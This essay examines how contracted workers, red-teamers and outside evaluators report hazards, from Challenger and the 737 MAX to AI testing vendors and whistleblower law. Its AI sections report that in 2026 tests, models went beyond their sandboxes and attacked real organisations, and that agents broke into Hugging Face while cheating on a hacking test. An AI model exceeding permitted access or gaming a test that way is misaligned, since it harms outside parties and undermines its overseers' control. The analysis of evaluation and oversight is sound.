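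The analysis of the foam strike on Columbia shows why a client needs its own experts. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, another contractor, estimated the damage with a program tested only on far smaller pieces of debris. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Texas. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had doubts about it, but didn't consult the more experienced team in California. If NASA's managers had known the program in detail, they could have questioned the result.

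However, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance and a NASA engineer, Rodney Rocha, wanted better evidence and separately asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA's managers stopped the effort. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision close to irresponsible, but never sent it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. He was a permanent employee, but he had no more power over this decision than Boisjoly had over the launch in 1986.

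The investigators were probably right that outsourcing weakened NASA's judgement, but the case can't show by how much, because budget cuts and schedule pressure came at the same time. NASA also had more technical staff of its own before Challenger, and its managers still didn't listen to the engineers who were worried about the O-rings. In-house experts are useful only if managers want to hear from them, and *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, an article on Space.com, quotes the investigators' complaint that management "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications".

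### Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019)

Boeing's 737 MAX helps test whether contracting is the main reason that warnings fail. If it is, a company that uses its own permanent staff should do much better. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused the MCAS software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. A supplier wrote the software, but Boeing's own employees decided what it should do and assessed its safety.

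Some of those employees also had a formal duty to the public. The FAA lets Boeing appoint experienced staff as authorised representatives, who check the company's designs on the regulator's behalf while Boeing pays them. In its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, the US House transport committee described several concerns that these representatives and their colleagues had known about.

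In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that four authorised representatives knew about this and none told the FAA. In 2015, another representative rightly asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous, but Boeing kept the design.

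They may have cared even though they stayed silent towards the regulator. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some may have stayed quiet out of fear, others because they trusted the company and expected pilots to react faster in a real plane. Permanent employment gave them colleagues, experience and a long history with the organisation, but it also gave Boeing power over the rest of their careers.

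In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making too many mistakes. Production continued, and Pierson retired that summer. After the first crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on MCAS and on failures of design, training and maintenance, not on the factory, so a pause in production might not have prevented them. But Pierson's position was much like McDonald's, in that he was senior enough to be heard but did not have the authority to stop the work.

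The MAX case is strong evidence against the idea that permanent staff will reliably speak up because they belong to the organisation. It provides little evidence about whether contractors would have done better. An independent engineer might have felt freer to call the FAA, or might never have seen the simulator results.

### What accident reports leave out

The well-documented case of Thiokol's engineers is enough to refute the claim that contracted workers can't hold a professional ethos. But investigators mostly see failures, so contractors can seem to speak up less often than they do.

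Suppose that contractors notice 100 serious hazards and report 80 of them, and that their clients fix 70 of those. This leaves 10 hazards that clients ignored and 20 that contractors never reported. If one in ten of these causes an accident, investigators will write three reports, two about a contractor who kept quiet and one about a client who ignored a warning. The 70 successful warnings might appear only in maintenance logs. Anyone who read only the accident reports would think that contractors usually stay silent, although they reported four out of five of the hazards they noticed.

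Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Boisjoly said on the conference call that he couldn't quantify his concern, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If Challenger had survived, few people would remember the argument, and some at NASA might have concluded that Thiokol's engineers were too cautious.

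Witnesses also have reasons to protect themselves. At SabreTech, people contradicted one another about who had mentioned the caps or the box of generators. Federal prosecutors later charged the company, its maintenance director and two mechanics, and a jury acquitted the two men who stood trial. Investigators can compare accounts with documents, but hangar conversations rarely leave a written record.

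The facts of an accident can be fairly clear and still support different interpretations. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, observes that the presidential commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat damage to the O-rings as normal, and that the managers were following the rules as they understood them, not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. If the commission was right, the main lesson for staffing is to protect contractors from client pressure. That protection would still help under Vaughan's interpretation, but an organisation would also need outsiders who hadn't yet learned to see the damage as normal.

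## Contractors, vendors and outside evaluators in AI safety

AI developers bring in outsiders partly to look at their systems with fresh eyes, and partly to do routine work that would cost more in-house. These outsiders range from a data worker in Nairobi earning about $230 a month to researchers with office space inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### From piecework to expert evaluation

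Raters score an AI model's answers, and data workers label the material it learns from. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. The name comes from American war games in which some soldiers played the enemy, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Outside evaluators test a developer's models or safety practices without being part of the developer. They may work for a testing vendor, a non-profit such as METR, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

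| Who does the work | Who usually pays them | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and data workers | A vendor, or a platform that pays by the task | Very little |
| Outsourced and gig red-teamers | A vendor or a platform, by the hour or the task | How to provoke the model, within set instructions |
| Experts whom a developer invites to test a model | The developer, though some receive no money | Which scenarios to try |
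| Testing vendors' staff | The vendor | How to design and run the tests, within a scope agreed with the developer |
| Non-profit evaluators | The non-profit, sometimes with a developer's money or computing power | What to look for, as far as the developer gives them access |
| Government institutes' staff | The government | How to run the institute's own tests |

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, also count unpaid volunteers among red teamers. More than 2,000 volunteers tested large models at DEFCON, a hacking conference, in 2023. Experts aren't always paid either. More than 50 helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Gillespie and colleagues say that developers tend to reward such experts with prestige, free use of their models or the chance of a job. However, in *Strengthening our safety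 ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it now offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline it.

The differences in control matter more here than the differences in pay, because evidence about piecework doesn't apply to expert evaluation. Raters with productivity targets have little opportunity to question how the developer is testing its model, and they could lose their jobs without anyone outside the vendor noticing. It is therefore hard to infer how evaluators would behave from raters' silence, or how raters would behave from an evaluator's public criticism of a developer.

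### Raters who lost their jobs

Education is a poor way to tell the two kinds of work apart. In 2025, Google ended the work of more than 200 contractors who had been improving its Gemini model and the AI summaries in its search results. Most of them worked for GlobalLogic, a software company that Hitachi owns. Its "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD, but their job was to check a model's answers.

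Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, relaying a Wired report, says some of the workers heard the project was ramping down, while others attributed the terminations to their complaints about pay and conditions. Workers had tried to form a union earlier that year. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, which handles such disputes in the US. Google replied that GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions. The article includes no reply from GlobalLogic.

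The complaints don't prove retaliation. Google was reportedly developing a model to rate answers, which would be another reason to cut jobs. Complaining about one's own pay also differs from reporting a danger to the public. But raters who think their colleagues lost their jobs for complaining may not feel safe reporting anything else.

In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses captured intimate recordings, with little openness about what happened to them. The outsourcing firm Sama employed workers in Nairobi, Kenya, to train the AI for these glasses. On 16 April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies among these workers.

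In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed one of them under the name Grace. She had worked for Sama for over ten years, so she was a contracted worker for Meta but hardly a short-term one. She said staff had heard that Meta left because of the newspaper report. She also described a search for whoever had leaked the information, with threats to "deal with" them.

Sama said in a press release that it was following Kenyan employment law and supporting the affected workers "with care and respect". Meta maintained that Sama was the employer. Meta's reasons remain uncertain because neither company answered Arends's request for comment and the workers' account of them is second-hand.

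If a Sama worker did talk to the journalists, they protected the public at considerable personal risk, as a professional ethos requires. But the source may equally have been someone else, so the case is better evidence of what such a worker stands to lose than of a professional ethos. When a vendor depends on one large client, a worker who speaks out may endanger a thousand colleagues' jobs as well as their own. A Meta employee who leaked the same information would probably have risked only their own job.

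Google and Meta both said that someone else was the employer. Meta's answer is hard to reconcile with how closely it seems to have managed the work. Grace said the staff did everything in Meta's software, and according to Arends, Meta's tracking system recorded even their bathroom breaks. The petrochemical plants in Rebitzer's study gave up supervision to avoid responsibility, but Meta appears to have supervised the workers without taking responsibility for them.

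### Red-teamers, secrecy and strain

Red-teamers look better placed than the engineer at the chemical plant, because clients pay them to find faults and they usually risk nothing by reporting one. But a red-teamer who has signed a confidentiality agreement may never learn whether the developer fixed the problem, and can't easily tell anyone else if it didn't. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red-teamers find ever get fixed.

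Permanent employees are not clearly freer than contractors. Gillespie and colleagues note that a developer's own red-teamers may be unable to refuse an assignment and may break a confidentiality agreement if they raise concerns in public. A gig worker can turn down an unpleasant task and lose only the fee.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model before the developer has fixed it. But secrecy also isolates people. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers to the content moderators who remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Moderators often sign secrecy agreements too, and most never see what good their work does, like the English locum surgeon who asked for feedback and never received it.

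If an ethos comes from the occupation, this isolation could stop one from forming, because people who can't discuss their work can't teach one another what good work is. Some red-teamers do share strategies in informal online groups. Gillespie and colleagues value these groups mainly as emotional support, but they are also the closest thing many red-teamers have to Goode's community without a territory.

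Red-teamers need support because the work can be very unpleasant. A red-teamer may have to write as a racist or a sex trafficker would, get the model to help, and then record how harmful the answer was. Acting against one's moral code can cause distress that researchers call moral injury. According to Pendse and colleagues, red-teamers in earlier research reported moral injury, guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

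Being cruel to a computer program can distress people. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed signs of real stress, even though they knew she didn't exist. They showed less stress when they communicated with her only by text, as most red-teamers do with a model.

It is unclear how common serious distress is among red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay rather than a study, and Pendse and colleagues argue largely by analogy with other occupations. Anthropic hired several hundred untrained workers online to make an early model behave badly, and they mostly felt positive about the task. The organisers of the DEFCON event pointed out that nobody had used the therapists on call, though people don't always ask for help when they need it.

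Contract status probably makes the strain harder to bear. Pendse and colleagues say that many red-teamers, like many moderators, are not full-time employees of the companies they serve and so may lack benefits that cover mental healthcare. A red-teamer without support might sensibly avoid the worst subjects. The developer would then get a less thorough test and might attribute this to lack of effort.

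### Irregular and the open connection

Gig red-teamers usually work on systems that somebody else has set up, but testing vendors set up their own, so their mistakes can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. The vendor Irregular tests how good AI models are at hacking. Developers switch off a model's safeguards for such tests to see the worst it can do. In tests in 2026, Irregular meant to confine the models to a simulated environment with no internet access, but a mistake left the connection open, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations' systems.

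In one test, Irregular, OpenAI's testing partner, invented a name for the target that happened to match a real web address. OpenAI's model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular identified the incident and notified the company on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't explain what led Irregular to look.

The public learned of the breaches from the developers. OpenAI published its account on 4 August, and Meta made a similar disclosure on 6 August, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026). Anthropic said its models had breached three companies and that the earliest incidents dated from April. So the fault seems to have lasted about three months before Irregular told OpenAI.

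The developers attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular told Semafor that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no problems remained open. That may be accurate, but it is a weak defence, because it means the models could get out without difficulty. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt calls keeping models off the internet one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs another testing firm and so has a reason to be lenient, was more sympathetic and thought the industry probably needed new best practices.

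The developers also bear some responsibility. They removed the safeguards, which left Irregular's setup as the main barrier between the models and everyone else. If any of the three checked that barrier, the check missed the problem. The NTSB held that ValuJet had to oversee the maintenance it contracted out, and the same reasoning would apply to a developer that contracts out a dangerous test. OpenAI didn't explicitly accept blame, but it promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and what isolation, monitoring and incident reporting it expects.

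Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reports that the company has also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular is writing a paper on safe testing for others to use.

Nobody appears to have checked a basic safeguard for months, which is a serious failure to meet the standard. But Irregular told OpenAI about a mistake that could have lost the company its contract, and it plans to share what it has learned. This is modest evidence of a professional ethos, though it would be stronger if the victims had been unlikely to trace the attacks themselves.

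The Next Web argues that the danger comes from so many developers depending on one small company. (Its article also counts OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI says was a separate incident.) The argument is partly right. If each vendor has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year, and three developers each use a different vendor, the chance that at least one developer has a breach is about 14%, and the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. If they share a vendor, the chance of a breach is only 5%, but a breach affects all three. Sharing a vendor therefore makes breaches rarer but larger, while the expected number of developers affected stays the same.

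### The same kind of failure at a public institute

UK AISI had a similar incident in the same month, during hacking tests its own staff ran without a vendor. Models again went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. The institute counted 19 such events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the other model.

| | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
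| Internet connection | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Start | April 2026 for the earliest known incidents | 25 July 2026 |
| Detection | Date unknown | 28 July, by the institute's security monitoring |
| OpenAI informed | 29 July | 3 August |
| Known effect | Models compromised real organisations | Models used real outside accounts and services without permission |

Vendor status can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI has no contract to renew or investors to satisfy, and it also lost control of what the models did. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. The institute says this lack of explicit instruction may have been a cause.

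The institute noticed the problem within three days and contained it about an hour later, much faster than the three months in Irregular's case. But the institute knew that its models were online and had a reason to watch what they did there, whereas Irregular thought there was no connection to watch. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that public servants are more careful than a vendor's employees. The institute was also not especially quick to tell OpenAI, which heard six days after the discovery.

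A vendor might still have a financial reason to spend less on monitoring than a public body does. One incident at each can't show whether that happened here, especially without a count of the tests each had run safely.

### METR and Redwood Research as investigators

Developers' own staff can also lose control of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, documented the incident, and that METR was later also investigating Anthropic's incidents.

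Three people, two of them from METR, did the work on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave them two days and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote publicly that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident.

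Mother Jones treats these admissions as signs that the study was incomplete, which it was. The NTSB, by comparison, took 15 months to investigate the ValuJet crash. But the admissions are also quite good evidence of a professional ethos, because the investigators could have made their report look more authoritative by leaving them out. The investigators had no long history with OpenAI, and they published findings about a company whose cooperation they would need again.

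OpenAI had a good deal of power over METR, even if it didn't use that power to stop the report. An evaluator that accepts no money still needs access to the next model, so it depends on the developer's goodwill much as the engineer at the chemical plant depends on a contract renewal. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the post so readers could take them into account.

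Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat an assessor's work for the company as confidential, along with the terms of the contract itself, and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes. The engineer in the NSPE board's 2014 case had signed a similar agreement and couldn't disclose the cause of a structural failure without the client's consent. However, some of OpenAI's terms allow disclosures that the law requires, and OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results.

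Independence also can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure a result reveals much beyond the test's particular setting. An honest, expert evaluator who is free to publish could still wrongly reassure people about a model.

Outside evaluators are also limited by timing, because they have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

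### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to do so. On 12 September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that mentions independent outside auditors or evaluators.

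More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what embedded evaluation would need to be credible. It says that evaluators should control what they publish, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the developer.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator doesn't meet that last condition. Anthropic picked Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and planned to pay for the evaluation itself. Accenture might still do honest work, as auditors paid by the companies they audit often do. But its staff would know that an embarrassing report could affect much more than the evaluation contract.

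Anthropic's arrangement with METR is considerably stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report from October, says that the researchers received company laptops and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. At the time, METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Other evaluators, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carried out narrower reviews and needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

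On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have published some of their terms, which differ from METR's terms with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
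| Talking to employees | Encouraged | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told about others | – |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but may ask for narrow redactions | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI is providing Transluce with computing power, equipment and a workspace, but is not otherwise paying it. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. These rights are valuable because they let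 outsiders see when a developer is withholding something.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there covers less than METR had proposed. Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help monitor and debug the training of OpenAI's models, and that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is useful safety work, but the arrangement resembles an ordinary vendor contract.

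Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a research group, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. She wanted them to talk freely to employees because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said embedded auditing would fail if OpenAI was hiring auditors "to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for these arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

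Korbak's objection fits Ang and Slaughter's evidence about narrow jobs. An assessor with a limited scope could miss a serious problem just outside that scope, no matter how conscientious its staff are. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but it also chooses what its critics can see.

Wider access also has limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators keeping inspectors permanently inside large banks, but Krell points out that those inspectors come in teams and rotate. Rotation would also reduce the risk that evaluators gradually come to see a developer's warning signs as normal, as Vaughan thought the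 people around the shuttle did.

In late November, the blogger thezvi welcomed the four OpenAI projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's promise and that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This seems right based on the published terms. At the start of December 2026, METR had close to an employee's access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had not promised anyone as much. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI was due to begin that month and last six weeks, so it would end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader one, but have not settled the details.

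## Accountability and protection for contractors who report hazards

Contracted work often makes it hard to say who should answer for a mistake. If an outside evaluator misses a dangerous fault in a model, the developer can say that independent experts tested it, the evaluator can reply that it tested only what the developer let it see, and both may be right. A contracted worker who reports a hazard may also find that nobody has a duty to protect them.

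### Who answers for a contracted worker's error

American and English courts normally make an employer pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. As managers at the petrochemical plants knew, a client usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence unless it kept control of the work. The client may also be liable if it chose a plainly unfit contractor, or if the law doesn't let it delegate the duty involved, as with some unusually dangerous jobs.

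An employer is normally liable for its employees' mistakes, whether they are a vendor's staff or an organisation's own fixed-term hires. A court may hold either the agency or the client responsible for an agency worker's mistake. Workers can also be liable for their own negligence. Victims seldom pursue an employee whose employer has more money, but an independent contractor has no employer to pay instead.

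An accident can cause more damage than the plant, the vendor and the engineer together have to pay for, as in this invented example. A vendor's engineer gets a pressure calculation wrong, and the resulting explosion does $5 million of damage to the neighbours' homes. Because the plant did not supervise the work, a court holds only the vendor and the engineer liable. The vendor has $1 million of insurance and $200,000 of its own, and the engineer has almost nothing. The neighbours therefore bear about $3.8 million of the damage.

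The gap also affects spending on prevention. If the chance of the explosion was 1% a year, a check that removed the risk would save $50,000 a year on average. The vendor and its insurer would save only $12,000 of that, so they wouldn't pay $20,000 for the check, and neither would the plant. Making the plant liable for whatever the vendor can't pay would give it a reason to have someone check the calculation.

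Damages are a poor remedy when a contractor fails to report a hazard. A court can usually find out who made a calculation, but it is much harder to hold someone responsible for not giving a warning that no contract required. If the engineer at the chemical plant works only on the pipework and says nothing about the relief valve, the engineer can say that valves were outside the contract, and the manager can say that nobody mentioned a problem. A licensing body can still discipline a licensed engineer for staying silent, but no such body oversees an unlicensed software tester.

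For AI, regulators seem likely to start with the developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and they concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the suit doesn't settle who would pay when a vendor's mistake lets models out, as Irregular's did.

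### What speaking up costs

Liability gives people a reason to avoid mistakes, but it does little for someone who wants to report one and might lose work for it. In the following example, the figures are invented and everyone earns 10,000 a month.

| Worker | Added risk of losing the work after a report | Months of income lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who would lose a six-month renewal | 30% | 6 | 18,000 |
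| Permanent employee who would be out of work for six months | 5% | 6 | 3,000 |
| Contractor who would find new work within a month | 30% | 1 | 3,000 |

The contractor with other clients waiting is six times as likely as the employee to lose the work, but the contractor's expected loss is no greater. Outside demand for a worker's skills can therefore make up for a complete lack of job security. Contractors' willingness to report hazards should also depend heavily on the state of the market, because each extra month spent looking for work adds 3,000 to the contractor's expected loss but only 500 to the employee's. A recession should therefore silence contractors sooner than employees.

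Demand for a contractor's skills protects them only if it comes from employers willing to hire someone who reported a client. If the plant manager warns other plants in the area, the search may take four months instead of one, and the expected loss rises to 12,000. Rare skills don't help either if only one company needs them. An engineer who knows a single firm's reactors better than anyone else may be very well paid and still unable to leave.

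Permanent employees can have more to lose than their salary. In the example, an employee who also stood to lose 300,000 in shares would face an expected loss of 18,000, the same as the contractor with nowhere else to go. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and so risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few contracted red-teamers hold that much in a developer's shares.

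This assumes that people weigh only money. Some will report a hazard whatever the consequences for them, but an organisation that wants to hear about hazards shouldn't depend on finding only such people. If someone with no stake in the shutdown decided on renewal instead of the plant manager, that might cut the contractor's added risk from 30% to 5%. The expected loss would then be 3,000, even in a bad market.

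### Which contracted workers the law protects

Whistleblower laws are meant to lower the same risk by forbidding retaliation or making the employer pay for it. Such a law protects a contractor only if it covers both contractors and the danger being reported. Covering the danger is a particular problem in AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in June 2024 that ordinary laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

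| Law | Independent contractors | Vendors' employees | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the law treats them as employees | Probably not | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic AI risks; violations of SB 53's safety rules | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, and of the AI Act since August 2026 | In force through national laws |
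| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Uncertain | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, failures to respond to specific dangers | A bill, pending in November 2026 |
| US statutes on federal contractors | Uncertain | Yes, if the vendor has federal work | Specific dangers to public health or safety, gross waste, and lawbreaking tied to a contract | In force in December 2026 |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the largest and most capable models), protects "covered employees". It defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and doesn't mention contractors. The legislature probably knew it was leaving them out, because SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53's definition also excludes most of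 a developer's permanent staff, since few of them work on safety risks.

Some contractors may still qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. These are part of California's Labor Code, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer can prove otherwise, including by showing that the work is outside its usual business. That could be difficult for an AI developer that hires someone directly to test its models, although the code exempts many professional services. A testing vendor's staff are in a weaker position because their employer is plainly the vendor, not the developer.

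SB 53 may not last in its present form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a federal proposal would move the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In September, one of the proposal's sponsors hoped for a November hearing and a possible House vote in December.

The EU directive gives contracted workers much more protection. It covers self-employed people and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It forbids reprisals such as refusing to renew a temporary contract, cancelling a contract for services and blacklisting someone across an industry. If a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, whoever caused the harm has to prove that they had a good reason for their action. This matters a great deal when a client retaliates by letting a contract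 run out, because the client can nearly always say that the work was finished.

If the engineer's chemical plant were in Germany or France, and the undersized valve broke a law based on EU rules, the engineer would have a fairly strong case. The directive gives weaker protection where a danger breaks no law, though it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. Each member state has written its own version, so protection varies between countries.

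The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in American protections. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law or an AI company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. A vendor's employee might have to argue that the vendor is itself an AI company to be covered. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

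Vendors' employees already have good protection in the US if the client is the federal government. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two statutes that protect employees of contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, among others, and generally have three years to complain of retaliation to an agency's inspector general. They can later sue for reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. No agreement can waive these rights. The engineer who kept quiet about the apartment building's wiring because of a confidentiality agreement would have had less to worry about under such a rule.

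These statutes protect an employee from the contracting firm, so they are poorly suited to a self-employed person whose only grievance is that an agency didn't renew the contract. They also exclude the intelligence community, which could matter for people who test AI models for national security purposes.

On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. National Law Review points out that the order can't override the statutes and doesn't mention employees. But managers may be unsure how to treat an employee who has been talking to Congress, and a firm that could lose its federal contracts has a reason to be overcautious.

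The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act is a bill to strengthen these protections. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) lists it among the House's business for 30 November. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the House postponed it after an objection that too few members were present.

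A law that covers the right people can still fail to protect them, because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. If the contractor with an expected loss of 18,000 had an even chance of recovering the lost income in court, the expected loss would fall to 9,000 before legal costs, still three times that of the contractor who can find another client.

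### Duties that cross from one employer to another

Whistleblower laws help workers after they have reported a hazard. Other arrangements try to keep a contracted worker's duties from lapsing between employers by attaching those duties to the worker, to both firms, or to a public register.

British doctors have had to renew their licences periodically since the end of 2012. The process is the same in principle for locums and permanent doctors:

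1. The doctor collects evidence about their work, including training, complaints, serious incidents and feedback from patients and colleagues.
2. An appraiser goes through the evidence with the doctor every year.
3. A senior doctor at the organisation responsible for them makes a recommendation to the General Medical Council, usually every five years. For an agency locum, that organisation may be the agency.
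4. The council renews the licence, postpones the decision, or begins a process that can end in the doctor losing it.

Because the licence belongs to the doctor, it should in theory carry the doctor's record from hospital to hospital, but the hospitals have to supply the evidence. Ferguson and colleagues cite research describing organisations as go-betweens that carry out oversight on the regulator's behalf. Hospitals rarely write a report when a locum leaves, so an agency's appraiser may have a file of certificates but little evidence of how the doctor treated patients.

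In 2018, 8,810 doctors (3.6% of those on the register) worked mainly as locums. Many more are thought to do some locum work alongside a permanent job. The system probably suits them better because their main employer sees them every week.

There is little evidence that relicensing improves care, and the best comparison comes from America. Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared specialists at four veterans' medical centres whose certificates expired after ten years with others whose certificates never expired. They found no significant difference on ten measures of primary care. A modest benefit is still possible, because the study covered only about a hundred doctors and those with permanent certificates were older. The stronger argument for relicensing locums is that it could help a regulator catch the few dangerous doctors, which the study didn't test because it measured routine care.

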